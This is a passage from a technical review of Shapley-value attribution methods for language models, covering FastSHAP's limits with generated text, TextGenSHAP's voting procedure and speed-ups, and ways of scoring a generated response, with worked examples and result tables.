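*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) provides more direct evidence that FastSHAP's loss can work on BERT. It applies the loss to a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews, on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Each training step processes 32 masked texts (two texts with 16 coalitions each), the same number as in the failed attempt. Several differences from that attempt might matter. A masking surrogate supplies the coalition values, the explainer starts from the surrogate's weights, and hidden tokens are blocked from the attention layers instead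 of being replaced with padding tokens.

The paper tests a full-size explainer and a smaller one called AutoGnothi, a narrow network that runs alongside the frozen classifier and reuses its intermediate results. AutoGnothi has 17 million trainable weights instead of 128 million, and training it on one text at a time takes about 0.7 GB of memory instead of 2 GB. The scores below are areas under the inclusion and exclusion curves for 1,000 reviews.

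| Method | Inclusion (higher is better) | Exclusion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.889 | 0.462 |
| Full-size explainer | 0.962 | 0.173 |
| AutoGnothi | 0.959 | 0.100 |

Both explainers clearly beat KernelSHAP. The curves measure only how well the explainers rank tokens, but an explainer that had failed to train would be unlikely to rank them this well. The three days on an A100 are therefore good evidence that online training on language models can be slow and delicate, but only weak evidence that the method is unsuited to text.

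### Text of any length

There are at least two ways to handle texts of different lengths. In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) gave their explainers a fixed number of outputs, at least as many as the number of tokens in the dataset's longest text. For one set of sentence pairs, they used 130 outputs and padded shorter inputs to that length. This worked reasonably well, but a longer text wouldn't fit, and the output layer has to learn separate weights for each position.

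Yang and colleagues' explainer avoids both problems by applying the same linear layer to every token, which gives one score per token for any text up to BERT's maximum length. FastSHAP's loss also works for texts of different lengths, because the Shapley kernel and the efficiency correction need only the number of tokens in each text. Only the explainer's output layer therefore has to change.

This explainer scores tokens only for the label that the classifier chose, which the explainer has to infer from the text. With two labels, these scores are enough to explain either probability, because the probabilities sum to 1 and a token's Shapley value for one label is therefore the negative of its value for the other. MNLI has three labels, so explaining any of them on request would take three scores per token. This is easy to arrange because the list of labels is fixed.

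## A free-text answer: where the FastSHAP recipe stops working

Unlike a sentiment classifier, a language model that answers a question in its own words has no fixed list of labels to choose from. In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) argued that existing fast methods for Shapley values therefore cannot be applied to free text. Citing FastSHAP, they wrote that "all existing methods require prespecification of candidate outputs". Jethani and colleagues had expected FastSHAP to make fast explanations possible for language as well as images.

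An example from Enouen and colleagues is a good test. A user asks a language model who won the first Nobel Prize in physics and supplies ten passages from a search. Passage 1 is a list of laureates, with Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner, in 1901. Passage 4 is about Norwegian Americans and mentions Ernest Lawrence, who won in 1939. The model answers "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The ten passages are the players, and the user wants to know how much each one contributed to that answer.

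### An output for every possible answer

FastSHAP's explainer outputs one vector of Shapley values per class, so the first step is to list the classes. Here they are all the texts that the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer of ten tokens, their number is

$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$$

For ten players and a ten-token answer, the explainer's last layer would have to output about $10^{48}$ numbers, one for each player and each possible answer. A one-token answer would be manageable, since 50,000 possible answers and ten players require only 500,000 numbers, and language models already have an output layer with one entry per vocabulary token. A second token raises the number of possible answers to 2.5 billion, and a 200-token response has about $10^{940}$.

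The language model itself avoids this problem because it never computes the whole list. It defines a probability for every possible text, but ordinary generation produces only one text or a few.

A shorter list, such as every physics laureate, would work for this question because it turns the task back into classification. But the next user may ask about tax law, and the explainer's output layer can't change after training.

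### Drawing answers at random

During training, FastSHAP also draws the class uniformly, so that the explainer learns about improbable classes too. With free text, uniform draws would produce almost only nonsense. Suppose that 100 of the 50,000 tokens would make sense at each position. The chance that all ten tokens in an answer make sense is then $(1/500)^{10}$, or about $10^{-27}$. At a million draws per second, it would take roughly 30 trillion years to get the first sensible answer.

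Training on the nonsense answers wouldn't help. If a coalition's value is the probability of the answer, that value is practically zero for every coalition, and the explainer learns to output zeros. If the value is the log-probability, the explainer learns how each passage changes the log-probability of a nonsense answer.

FastSHAP also uses the full list of classes to compute the loss for all of them together, and Jethani and colleagues prove that this never increases the random variation in the training steps. An explainer for free text can use only a few sampled answers per step, so its training will be noisier.

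### Imitating a distribution over whole texts

The masking surrogate's training loss is a KL divergence, which is a sum over the classes. For a language model, this sum runs over every possible text. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that nobody can expect to compute it exactly, because the number of texts is infinite without a length limit.

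However, sampling can estimate the KL divergence. The simplest estimator draws texts from the first model and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though a true KL divergence never is. Amini and colleagues improve on it by computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in a sampled text, then adding up the results. Each position takes only a sum over the vocabulary. Their estimate is also right on average, and its variance is never higher than the simple estimator's.

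Suppose the original model, with all ten passages, gives "Wilhelm" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "Marie" 0.1. Without passage 1, a surrogate gives them 0.3 and 0.7. For this token, the simple estimator yields 1.10 nine times out of ten and −1.95 otherwise. The exact calculation yields their weighted average, 0.79, every time.

A surrogate $q$ for a language model $p$ could therefore train on the loss

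$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p(w \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(w \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(w \mid x_S, y_{<t})}\Bigr]$$

where $y$ is a response that the original model generated from the full prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$, and $w$ runs over the vocabulary. On average this equals the divergence between the two distributions over whole texts, although no one has to list the texts. The responses come from the original model, which stays fixed, so one set of them can serve for the whole of training.

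A perfectly trained surrogate would output the conditional average, as before. With passage 1 hidden, that is the average probability of the answer over all the passages that might have been there instead. But the surrogate also has to be a language model, and probably a large one to imitate the original closely.

A surrogate may also be unnecessary, because a language model can read nine passages instead of ten. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains generated responses by deleting sentences from the prompt and running the original model on what remains. FastSHAP doesn't need a surrogate either, since it worked about as well with two other removal rules on the bank marketing data. But deletion changes what the Shapley values mean. They describe how the model reacts to a shorter prompt, which may be odd in its own way, for example if it begins with "He also won" and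 the sentence that named him is gone.

### The answer as an input

The huge output layer is an implementation choice. Jethani and colleagues define their explainer as a function that takes an input $x$ and a class $y$ and returns $d$ numbers. Their network takes only $x$ and returns the numbers for all classes at once, which is convenient when there are ten classes. An explainer for free text could take the passages, the question and the response together, and return ten numbers for that response alone. OperatorSHAP already does something similar by taking the output location as part of its input.

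The proof that FastSHAP's optimal explainer outputs exact Shapley values also holds for free-text answers. It treats each input-answer pair separately, so it does not depend on how many answers exist or how often each occurs. If training samples answers from the language model, the optimal explainer is exact for every input-answer pair that can be sampled.

Teacher forcing supplies the value function, so a training step doesn't need a list of answers. Here is how a step on the Nobel question could go, with made-up numbers. The response has a log-probability of −0.1 with all ten passages and −3.1 with none, so the explainer's numbers must sum to 3.0. After the efficiency correction, a half-trained explainer gives 1.2 to passage 1 and 0.2 to each of the others. The sampled coalition is passages 2 to 10, which gives a log-probability of −2.9, only 0.2 better than with no passages. The explainer's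 numbers for these nine passages sum to 1.8, which is 1.6 too high. The gradient step correctly lowers them and raises the number for passage 1.

ContextCite shows that scoring a given response works in practice. It deletes random subsets of the context's sentences, scores the original response each time, and fits a linear rule to the results, so it needs no other candidate answers. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. It can also explain a single statement within a response by scoring only that statement's tokens and treating everything before them as given. Its scores aren't Shapley values, because it weights the subsets differently and favours rules with few non-zero scores. It also isn't a learned explainer, since every new response requires new runs.

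Teacher forcing requires token probabilities, which providers of proprietary models often withhold. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) covers this case with other ways of turning the generated text into a number.

### One token at a time

Another reply to Enouen and colleagues is that a language model is a classifier that repeatedly chooses from a fixed vocabulary. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, conclude that any attribution method for classifiers can explain the choice of a single token. The 2024 version of *TextGenSHAP* nearly concedes this. It repeats the sentence about candidate outputs but adds that current methods for text can only apply tabular approaches one token after another, which is a much weaker claim than saying those approaches can't be applied.

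If the score is the log-probability, then by linearity each passage's Shapley value for the response is exactly the sum of its values for the individual tokens. In the Nobel example, most of the credit probably comes from "Wilhelm", because once the response contains it, "Conrad" and "Röntgen" are likely to follow no matter which passages are visible.

Walker and Ewetz object that such sums leave out any influence that passes through earlier parts of the response. Suppose the question had been how old the winner was, and the model wrote that Röntgen was born in 1845 and won in 1901, so he was 56. Teacher forcing keeps "1845" and "1901" in the response even when a passage is hidden, so the token "56" stays about as probable as before. The passage with the birth year then gets hardly any credit for it.

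The proposed remedy, CAGE, traces credit back through the earlier tokens to the prompt. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, it made explanations more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%. CAGE sets negative contributions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, so its scores are no longer Shapley values. The objection is most serious for someone who wants to explain only "56". An explanation of the whole response still credits the passage, because the passage made "1845" more probable.

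Another approach is to ignore the model's particular answer. *EnComp* (2026) describes a system that shortens passages before a language model reads them. Its network predicts how much removing each sentence would reduce the chance that the passage can answer the question. That target is a single number whatever the model writes, so there is no need to list possible answers. But if the model had wrongly answered "Marie Curie", the network would presumably still score the sentence about Röntgen highest, and the user would learn nothing about the mistake.

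### What is still hard about free text

Enouen and colleagues' claim is therefore right about FastSHAP as Jethani and colleagues built it, and about any other explainer with a separate output for each answer. It doesn't rule out a learned explainer for free text. An explainer that takes the response as input doesn't need a list of possible answers, but the learning problem is harder.

An explainer for a classifier is trained on thousands of examples of every class, whereas one for free text will rarely encounter the same long response twice. It has to generalise over pairs of a prompt and a response, and learn which differences between responses matter. If the answer changes from "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" to "Ernest Lawrence", the credit should move from passage 1 to passage 4, but if it is only shortened to "Röntgen", the credit should hardly move. Learned explainers sometimes fail even with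 two fixed labels, as the pizza review in *Selective Explanations* showed, and that paper tested language models only as classifiers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) provides some encouraging evidence. Its learned scoring function takes the response as an input and works on new responses, although its scores are not Shapley values.

The response is also unknown until the model has generated it. This matters little when a user asks about an answer already on the screen, but training requires generating responses for all the training prompts and deciding which kinds to include. An explainer trained only on the model's usual responses has not been trained for questions such as "Why didn't it answer Marie Curie?" FastSHAP covered such questions for classifiers by drawing classes uniformly during training. A reasonable substitute for text would be to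 add the responses the model gives when some passages are missing, since these are plausible alternatives.

It can be hard to predict what a model will answer when parts of its prompt are hidden. When Enouen and colleagues did this in the Nobel example, the model answered "Marie Curie" or "Ernest Lawrence". A classifier with missing columns shifts probability among the same classes, and one run gives the new probability of each. With generated text, teacher forcing shows only that the probability of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" has fallen from, say, 0.9 to 0.05. The lost 0.85 might have gone to one other answer or to hundreds. Enouen and colleagues deal with this by collecting new answers as they appear.

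Different texts can also mean the same thing, which is rarely true of class labels. "Marie Curie" and "Marie Sklodowska Curie" count as two answers, although they name one person. If hiding a passage led the model to write "Röntgen" instead of his full name, the probability of the full name would fall and the passage would get credit for the drop, even though the answer was still correct and essentially the same.

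Another complication is that language models usually pick tokens at random, while the guarantees of Shapley values assume deterministic inference, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP*. If a coalition's value depends on what the model writes, two runs on the same passages can give different values. Scoring a fixed response by teacher forcing avoids this, because no tokens are sampled. For scores that require new text, we can define the value as the average over many runs. By linearity, the Shapley values are then averages too, and the randomness of individual runs slows the explainer's training without changing what it learns.

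### Length and cost

The remaining difficulties would exist even if the model could answer only yes or no. Prompts vary in length and in the number of passages, and Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues give FastSHAP's fixed-length inputs as one reason it doesn't directly suit vision-language models. As with restaurant reviews, the solution is to apply one shared output layer to every token or to a summary vector for each passage. The response can also be any length, because the explainer takes it as input but doesn't score it.

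The other reason Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues give is the amount of computation, since each coalition requires a full pass through a large model. If a pass takes 0.3 seconds, one round of training on 40,000 examples with 32 coalitions per example takes about four and a half days on one machine, and training needs many rounds. Storing the estimates and reusing them, as in stochastic amortization, avoids most of the repetition.

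Estimating each explanation separately is also slow. Enouen and colleagues treated every token in ten passages as a player, sampled 100 orders, and generated new answers for the masked prompts. One explanation took 12 hours for a smaller model and 20 hours for a larger one. With teacher forcing, a short response adds only a few tokens to each pass, so the amount of computation depends mostly on the model's size and the prompt's length.

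### FastSHAP's assumptions, one by one

In the table below, "repairable" means that a change to the method could restore what the assumption provided, even if no one has built and tested that change for Shapley values of generated text.

| FastSHAP's assumption | For generated text | Specific to free text? | Reason or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair of an input and an answer is a separate least squares problem | Holds | – | The proof doesn't depend on the number of answers |
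| The values of the full and empty inputs are available for the efficiency correction | Holds | – | Teacher forcing takes one pass for each |
| Each coalition has one definite value | Holds for a fixed response, repairable otherwise | Yes | Average over several generated texts |
| All possible answers are known before training | Fails | Yes | Hidden passages lead to answers that nobody listed |
| The explainer has a separate output for each answer | Repairable | Yes | Give the explainer the response as an input |
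| Uniform draws cover every answer of interest | Repairable | Yes | Draw responses from the model, with full and partly hidden prompts |
| Each training step can use all answers together | Fails | Yes | Sampled responses make the steps noisier |
| The surrogate can match the probabilities of all answers | Repairable | Yes | Estimate the divergence token by token, or delete passages and use no surrogate |
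| Training covers the cases that users ask about | Repairable in part | Mostly | The explainer must generalise to new pairs of prompt and response |
| Every input has the same number of players | Repairable | No, true of any text | Use one shared output layer for all players |
| Each run of the model takes little computation | Fails for large models | No, a matter of cost | Stored estimates reduce the number of runs, but each run takes as long as before |

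## TextGenSHAP: explaining generated answers without a learned explainer

Enouen and colleagues deal with the missing list of possible answers without training an explainer. For each answer it explains, their method, TextGenSHAP, repeatedly hides random parts of the prompt, has the language model write a new answer each time, and counts which parts changed the answer. It adds new answers to the list as they appear. TextGenSHAP is therefore related to permutation sampling, and much of the paper is about making the model runs faster.

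### Documents as voters

The counting rule comes from voting theory. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik adapted the Shapley value to measure power in committees. Members join a coalition in random order, and the credit goes to the member whose arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of orders in which that member gets the credit.

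In TextGenSHAP, the voters are tokens or documents in the prompt, and a coalition "elects" the answer that the model writes when only those players are visible. (Padding tokens take the place of the hidden text.) A player gets credit for an answer whenever adding that player makes the answer more probable. If $p(y \mid S)$ is the probability of answer $y$ when only coalition $S$ is visible, player $i$'s credit for $y$ is

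$$\phi_i^{+}(y) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\max\bigl(0,\; p(y \mid S \cup \{i\}) - p(y \mid S)\bigr)$$

The weights are the usual Shapley weights. The paper's appendix prints KernelSHAP's weights instead, which would give different results with three or more players. This looks like a slip, because the algorithm samples random orders, which produce the usual weights.

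The formula uses probabilities rather than log-probabilities because generation reveals only one answer or a few. Every other answer counts as having probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

All the experiments use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each coalition has exactly one answer. At the document level, the procedure is then permutation sampling with a different scoring rule. Whenever adding a document changes the answer, that document's count for the new answer goes up by one. A document's score for an answer is its count divided by the number of shuffles.

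In the Nobel example, passage 1 scored 100% for "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", so adding it produced that answer regardless of the order in which passages were added. Passage 5, about the physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer, scored 41% for "Marie Curie", and passage 4 scored 28% for "Ernest Lawrence".

### A two-document example

Suppose a user asks for the year of an event and supplies two documents, A and B. With no documents, the model answers "unknown". With A alone, it answers "1912", with B alone, it answers "1915", and with both, it answers "1912".

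| Order of joining | Answers in turn | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | "unknown", "1912", "1912" | A for "1912" |
| B, A | "unknown", "1915", "1912" | B for "1915", then A for "1912" |

Averaged over the two orders, A earns 1 for "1912" and B earns 0.5 for "1915". Ordinary Shapley values also count the losses, and they come out differently:

| Answer | A, signed | B, signed | Signed total | A, gains only | B, gains only | Gains-only total |
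|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "1915" | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "unknown" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model doesn't answer "1915" when given no documents or both documents, so efficiency requires the values for "1915" to sum to 0. The signed values do, but the gains-only credits sum to 0.5. TextGenSHAP's scores therefore don't satisfy efficiency and aren't Shapley values in the usual sense. In an ordinary committee, an extra supporter never turns a win into a loss, so counting only gains leaves nothing out.

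The gains-only score also hides negative effects, such as A's −0.5 for "1915", which shows that A steers the model away from that answer. The credits don't have a fixed total either. With greedy decoding, they sum to the average number of times the answer changes as documents are added, which is 1.5 here. A prompt with an unstable answer therefore has higher scores overall, which makes scores hard to compare between prompts.

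One reason to leave out the losses is that a player's signed values sum to zero over all answers, because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1. Gains alone give a usable measure of total influence. But the losses could be included even when the possible answers aren't listed. Subtracting one from a document's count for the old answer each time the answer changes would give estimates of the signed Shapley values from the same model runs.

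The published pseudocode also starts each order with an empty text instead of the model's answer to a prompt with no documents, so the first document nearly always gets credit. If an irrelevant document C were added to A and B, it would come first in a third of the orders and get 1/3 credit for "unknown". This breaks the dummy property, but one extra model run with no documents would fix this problem.

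### Short answers and greedy decoding

Greedy decoding makes the scores change abruptly. Suppose the answer is a single token and only two tokens are plausible. A document that raises the answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 gets full credit, while one that raises it from 0.51 to 0.99 gets none.

Random decoding would cause a different problem. Suppose the model answers "1912" or "1915" with equal probability whatever the prompt contains. If the method generated one answer per coalition, a useless document would appear to change the answer half the time and receive an average score of 0.25 for each year. Signed changes would average out to zero, but these scores would not because they count only gains. Estimating each probability from many generated answers would reduce this bias, but would take many more runs.

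Exact matching of texts also restricts the method to short answers. In a 200-token response, hiding almost any part of the input is likely to change at least one word. Nearly every document would then receive credit for texts that appear only once, and the scores would be of little use for identifying which documents mattered. Enouen and colleagues tested questions with short factual answers, where the same few texts recur.

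### Passages, then sentences, then words

TextGenSHAP first reduces the number of players. It scores whole passages, keeps those above a threshold of 10% or 30%, and scores the sentences in them. It then scores the words in the sentences that pass the same kind of test.

Scoring whole passages first can save many model runs. If a prompt has ten passages of 150 tokens each, adding every token separately takes 1,500 runs per order, or 150,000 for 100 orders. Scoring the passages takes ten runs per order. If one passage passes, scoring its tokens takes another 159 runs per order, 150 for the tokens and nine for the other passages, which are each added whole. The total for 100 orders is 16,900 runs, and the sentence stage reduces it further.

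This changes what the scores mean. The tokens of a passage now always join one after another, so no token is tested alongside only part of another passage. With signed contributions, this gives the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for players who belong to groups. The values of a passage's tokens then sum to the value of the passage. If only gains are counted, the sums may differ. For example, if A and B were two sentences in one document, the document would score 1 for "1912", while its sentences' scores would total 1.5.

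The threshold can also exclude important passages. If five passages contain the same answer and any one of them is enough, whichever is added first gets the credit, so each scores 20%. With a threshold of 30%, TextGenSHAP would examine none of them.

### Faster model runs

The other accelerations shorten each run. Ordinary speculative decoding drafts a few tokens and has the model check them in one pass. TextGenSHAP can draft whole answers, because masked versions of one prompt often lead to the same answer. It stores earlier answers in a tree, where "Marie Curie" and "Marie Sklodowska Curie" share their first branch.

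For each new masked prompt, the model checks the whole tree in one pass. An attention mask makes each token depend only on the tokens before it on its own branch. If the model's top choices follow a branch to its end, that branch is the answer. Otherwise, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the new answer joins the tree. The answers are the same as they would be without the tree, and a check that finds no matching branch adds only one pass.

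The remaining accelerations suit a particular model architecture. The tested models belong to the T5 family, in which an encoder reads the prompt and a decoder writes the answer. In a variant called Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), the encoder reads each passage separately and only the decoder combines them, so a passage's encoding doesn't depend on which other passages are present. TextGenSHAP encodes every passage once, then hides passages by blocking the decoder's access to them. It can also decode answers for many coalitions at the same time.

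FiD also makes block-sparse attention possible. Tokens in different passages don't interact in the encoder, so the software can skip computing attention between them. With ten passages of equal length, only a tenth of the token pairs remain.

Most current language models can't reuse encodings so easily, because they have no separate encoder and each token's representation depends on all the text before it. Removing passage 1 changes the representations of passages 2 to 10, so the model has to process them again.

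### Timings

Without acceleration, token-level explanations took 12 and 20 hours, as mentioned in the previous section. The table shows how much the hierarchy and the answer tree reduced those times on one A100 graphics card. Its ranges cover different thresholds.

| Model | Plain permutation sampling | With the hierarchy | With the hierarchy and answer tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 12.3 hours | 49 minutes to 2.3 hours | 10 to 35 minutes |
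| T5-XXL | 20.3 hours | 2.0 to 4.8 hours | 1.1 to 4.2 hours |

The fastest times use a 30% threshold for both passages and sentences. Most of the speed-up comes from the hierarchy, which cuts the time for T5-XXL from 20.3 hours to about two. At that threshold, the answer tree makes the smaller model almost five times faster but the larger one less than twice as fast. Using ten orders instead of 100 reduces the time for T5-XXL from about two hours to five minutes but makes the scores noisier.

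The test prompts suit the hierarchy because each has one passage with the answer and nine distractors. If several passages passed the threshold, TextGenSHAP would have to examine all of them, and the hierarchy would save less computation.

Document-level explanations are much faster. For the FiD model, the answer tree reduced the time from 5.25 minutes to 1.41 minutes. With reused encodings, the time was 2.75 minutes when the decoder handled one coalition at a time, 23.6 seconds with ten, and 8.51 seconds with 100. Much of the gain therefore comes from parallel decoding, which reuse makes practical by saving memory.

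TextGenSHAP is not an amortised method. It has no training stage and so no break-even point, and it can explain the first answer from a new model straight away. But each later explanation takes as long as the first. With ten documents and 100 orders, even a document-level explanation needs up to 1,000 answers from the decoder. At 1.1 hours each, 1,000 token-level explanations for T5-XXL would take about 46 days on one card.

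### Ranking passages with the scores

The researchers don't compare the scores with converged values, and comparison with other explanation methods was mostly infeasible, according to the paper's limitations section. Their main quantitative test is indirect. A search model retrieves Wikipedia passages for a question, TextGenSHAP scores them, and the researchers rerank them by score. If the scores identify useful passages, more of the relevant ones should move to the top.

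The questions come from Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, and the English part of MIRACL, a retrieval dataset. The figures are areas under the recall curve, which plots the share of relevant passages found against the number retrieved, so higher is better. The researchers also tested Banzhaf versions of the method, in which each document is visible with a fixed probability of 50% or 10%.

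| Ranking method | Natural Questions | MIRACL, original labels | MIRACL, extended labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search model alone | 84.23 | 80.18 | 84.53 |
| TextGenSHAP | 88.53 | 77.33 | 86.43 |
| Banzhaf, 50% | 88.56 | 78.19 | 86.17 |
| Banzhaf, 10% | 88.74 | 82.38 | 86.53 |
| Attention scores | 88.35 | 78.27 | 84.30 |

On Natural Questions, TextGenSHAP improved on the search model by more than four points, but ranking by the model's attention scores did nearly as well. On MIRACL with its original labels, TextGenSHAP made the ranking almost three points worse.

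Enouen and colleagues blame MIRACL's labels. Annotators judged only ten passages per question out of millions, so a method gets no credit for finding a good but unlabelled passage. To test this explanation, they had T5-XXL answer each question from the passages labelled relevant, then used those answers to judge the other passages. With these extended labels, TextGenSHAP beat the search model by about two points.

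The MIRACL evidence is mixed. Some of the original labels are certainly wrong. For the question "What do grasshoppers eat?", annotators gave the label "irrelevant" to a passage that describes grasshoppers as plant-eaters. But the extended labels may favour TextGenSHAP, because they depend on short answers from a T5 model, and TextGenSHAP gives passages higher scores for changing a T5 model's short answer.

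The 10% Banzhaf version was the only one to beat the search model on all three measures. One reason may be that it gives more credit to passages that repeat each other. If five passages contain the same answer, each changes the model's answer only when the other four are hidden. When each passage is visible 10% of the time, that happens with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66%, compared with a Shapley–Shubik credit of 20%. Higher scores are easier to distinguish from sampling noise. With ten samples, this version had already reached 88.61 on Natural Questions and 81.39 on MIRACL's original labels. The Shapley weights may be a poor choice for search, where every relevant passage should rank high.

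The researchers also used the scores to choose which passages T5-XXL should read before answering. On Natural Questions, this raised the area under its accuracy curve from 50.54 to 52.72. The paper's headline gain of 5 to 10 points roughly matches a different comparison, between the method when allowed three or five answers and a majority vote.

### Newer models and later work

The tested models are old. T5 dates from 2020, the FiD version from 2021 and the other versions from 2022. T5-large and T5-XXL were trained on contexts of 512 tokens, far shorter than the prompts in these tests. There appears to be no published replication on newer models, so it is unknown how much of the speed-up would carry over to them.

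*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, a later paper, also starts with large units such as paragraphs and examines only the most important ones in detail. It describes TextGenSHAP as requiring access to output probabilities. The answer tree does need them, but with greedy decoding the vote needs only the generated texts. A slower version without the tree could therefore explain a proprietary model that returns only text.

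Other researchers replace the vote with a measure of how well each coalition supports the original response. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from a biomedical dataset. Each question came with ten documents, so they computed exact Shapley values from all 1,024 coalitions and compared them with estimates from 32, 64 or 100 coalitions. They found that even with this value function, the scores are hard to interpret when documents repeat or complement each other.

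*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the response fixed, and limits model calls to ten per document. The method runs KernelSHAP repeatedly on random subsets of the stored results and averages the estimates, which needs no further calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, relevant documents received consistently high scores and irrelevant ones scored close to zero. The models often made no use of the search system's top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some set-ups, such mismatches affected more than 70% of questions.

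*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids running the model on coalitions. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A coalition's value is the weighted sum, over the key points, of the best support that any of its sources provides. This rule is simple enough that Shapley values can be computed exactly. If source A supports a point with a score of 0.9 and source B with 0.6, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.3. But these values measure how well the sources support the answer, so a source that the model never relied on can still get credit if it contains the same facts.

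## Scoring a generated text with one number

TextGenSHAP's vote records only whether an answer changed, so it suits short answers. Longer responses need a score that can change gradually, and a learned explainer needs one as its training target. Most tools use either the log-probability of the original response or the similarity between that response and a newly generated one. A few measure how much the model's whole next-token distribution changes. These scores can rank the same passages quite differently.

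### The log-probability of the original response

This score keeps the response fixed and measures how probable it remains when parts of the prompt are missing. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the value of coalition $S$ is

$$v(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_{<t})$$

where $x_S$ is the prompt with only the players in $S$ visible. With teacher forcing, each coalition takes one pass.

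Captum, an explanation library from Meta, uses this sum by default, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* presents MExGen, which divides the sum by $T$. Dividing doesn't change the ranking of passages for one response, but it shrinks the scores of long responses. For example, a drop of 4 in a single token becomes an average drop of 0.02 in a 200-token response.

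The SHAP library explains each response token separately. *Text to Text Explanation*, a worked example in its documentation, uses each token's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When the model is already nearly certain of a token, log-odds change much more than log-probabilities do. If a passage raises a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.9999, the log-probability rises by 0.01 and the log-odds by 4.6. Adding up log-odds over a response can therefore give a passage a lot of credit for changes that hardly affect what the model writes.

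Some providers return only a short list of top candidate tokens, and masking can make an original token too improbable to appear on it. MExGen's developers therefore assume access to probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In practice, an interface that scores user-supplied text is enough. For Granite 3.3, one of their models, they submitted the text to be scored and requested no new tokens.

A total can hide opposing effects, as an example from Miglani and colleagues shows. The prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the response lists his interests as "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Captum replaces each detail with plausible alternatives, such as another city, so that the prompt still reads naturally. Palm Coast gets a Shapley value of 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These sum to −0.07, so a single score for all three interests would make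 the city seem hardly to matter.

### The first token gets most of the credit

In the Nobel example, suppose that "Wilhelm", "Conrad" and "Röntgen" are one token each, and that masking passage 1 changes their log-probabilities as follows.

| Token | All passages | Passage 1 masked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm | −0.1 | −4.0 | 3.9 |
| Conrad | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Röntgen | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
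| Total | −0.4 | −4.4 | 4.0 |

The probability of "Wilhelm" falls from about 90% to 2%, while the later tokens barely change because teacher forcing keeps "Wilhelm" in the response. The total is still correct for the whole response, which has become about 55 times less probable.

In long responses, this concentrates credit at the few points where the text could have continued differently. If a response names Röntgen in its first sentence and again in its last, passage 1 gets credit for the first mention and almost none for the second. A user who asks only about the last sentence may wrongly conclude that the passage had no influence on it.

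Small changes can also add up. If masking another passage lowers the score of each of 200 tokens by 0.02, the total drop is again 4.0. A passage that slightly affects the style throughout can therefore get as much credit as the one that supplied the name. The scores of individual tokens distinguish the two cases.

### Tracing influence through the response

CAGE, the method that Walker and Ewetz proposed in December 2025, addresses the problem with late tokens by building an attribution graph:

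1. For each response token, an ordinary attribution method scores every token before it, in both the prompt and the response.
2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.
3. It then passes each response token's share back to the tokens that influenced it, until all the credit has reached the prompt.

If the matrix $A$ holds the shares from step 2, with one row for each token, the total influence is

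$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

where $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers paths through one response token, and so on. The series ends because influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones.

In the earlier example of Röntgen's age, suppose that passage A gives his birth year, passage B gives the year of the prize, and the direct shares are these made-up numbers:

| Response token | Passage A | Passage B | "1845" | "1901" |
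|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1845" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| "1901" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | – |
| "56" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Passage A has no direct influence on "56". Passing the credit back gives A a share of 0.53 and B a share of 0.47, which makes more sense because the age is calculated from both years. The paper also prints a sum that follows paths through only one response token. Taken literally, this sum gives A 0.49 and B 0.47 and omits the rest of the credit, so the matrix formula is safer.

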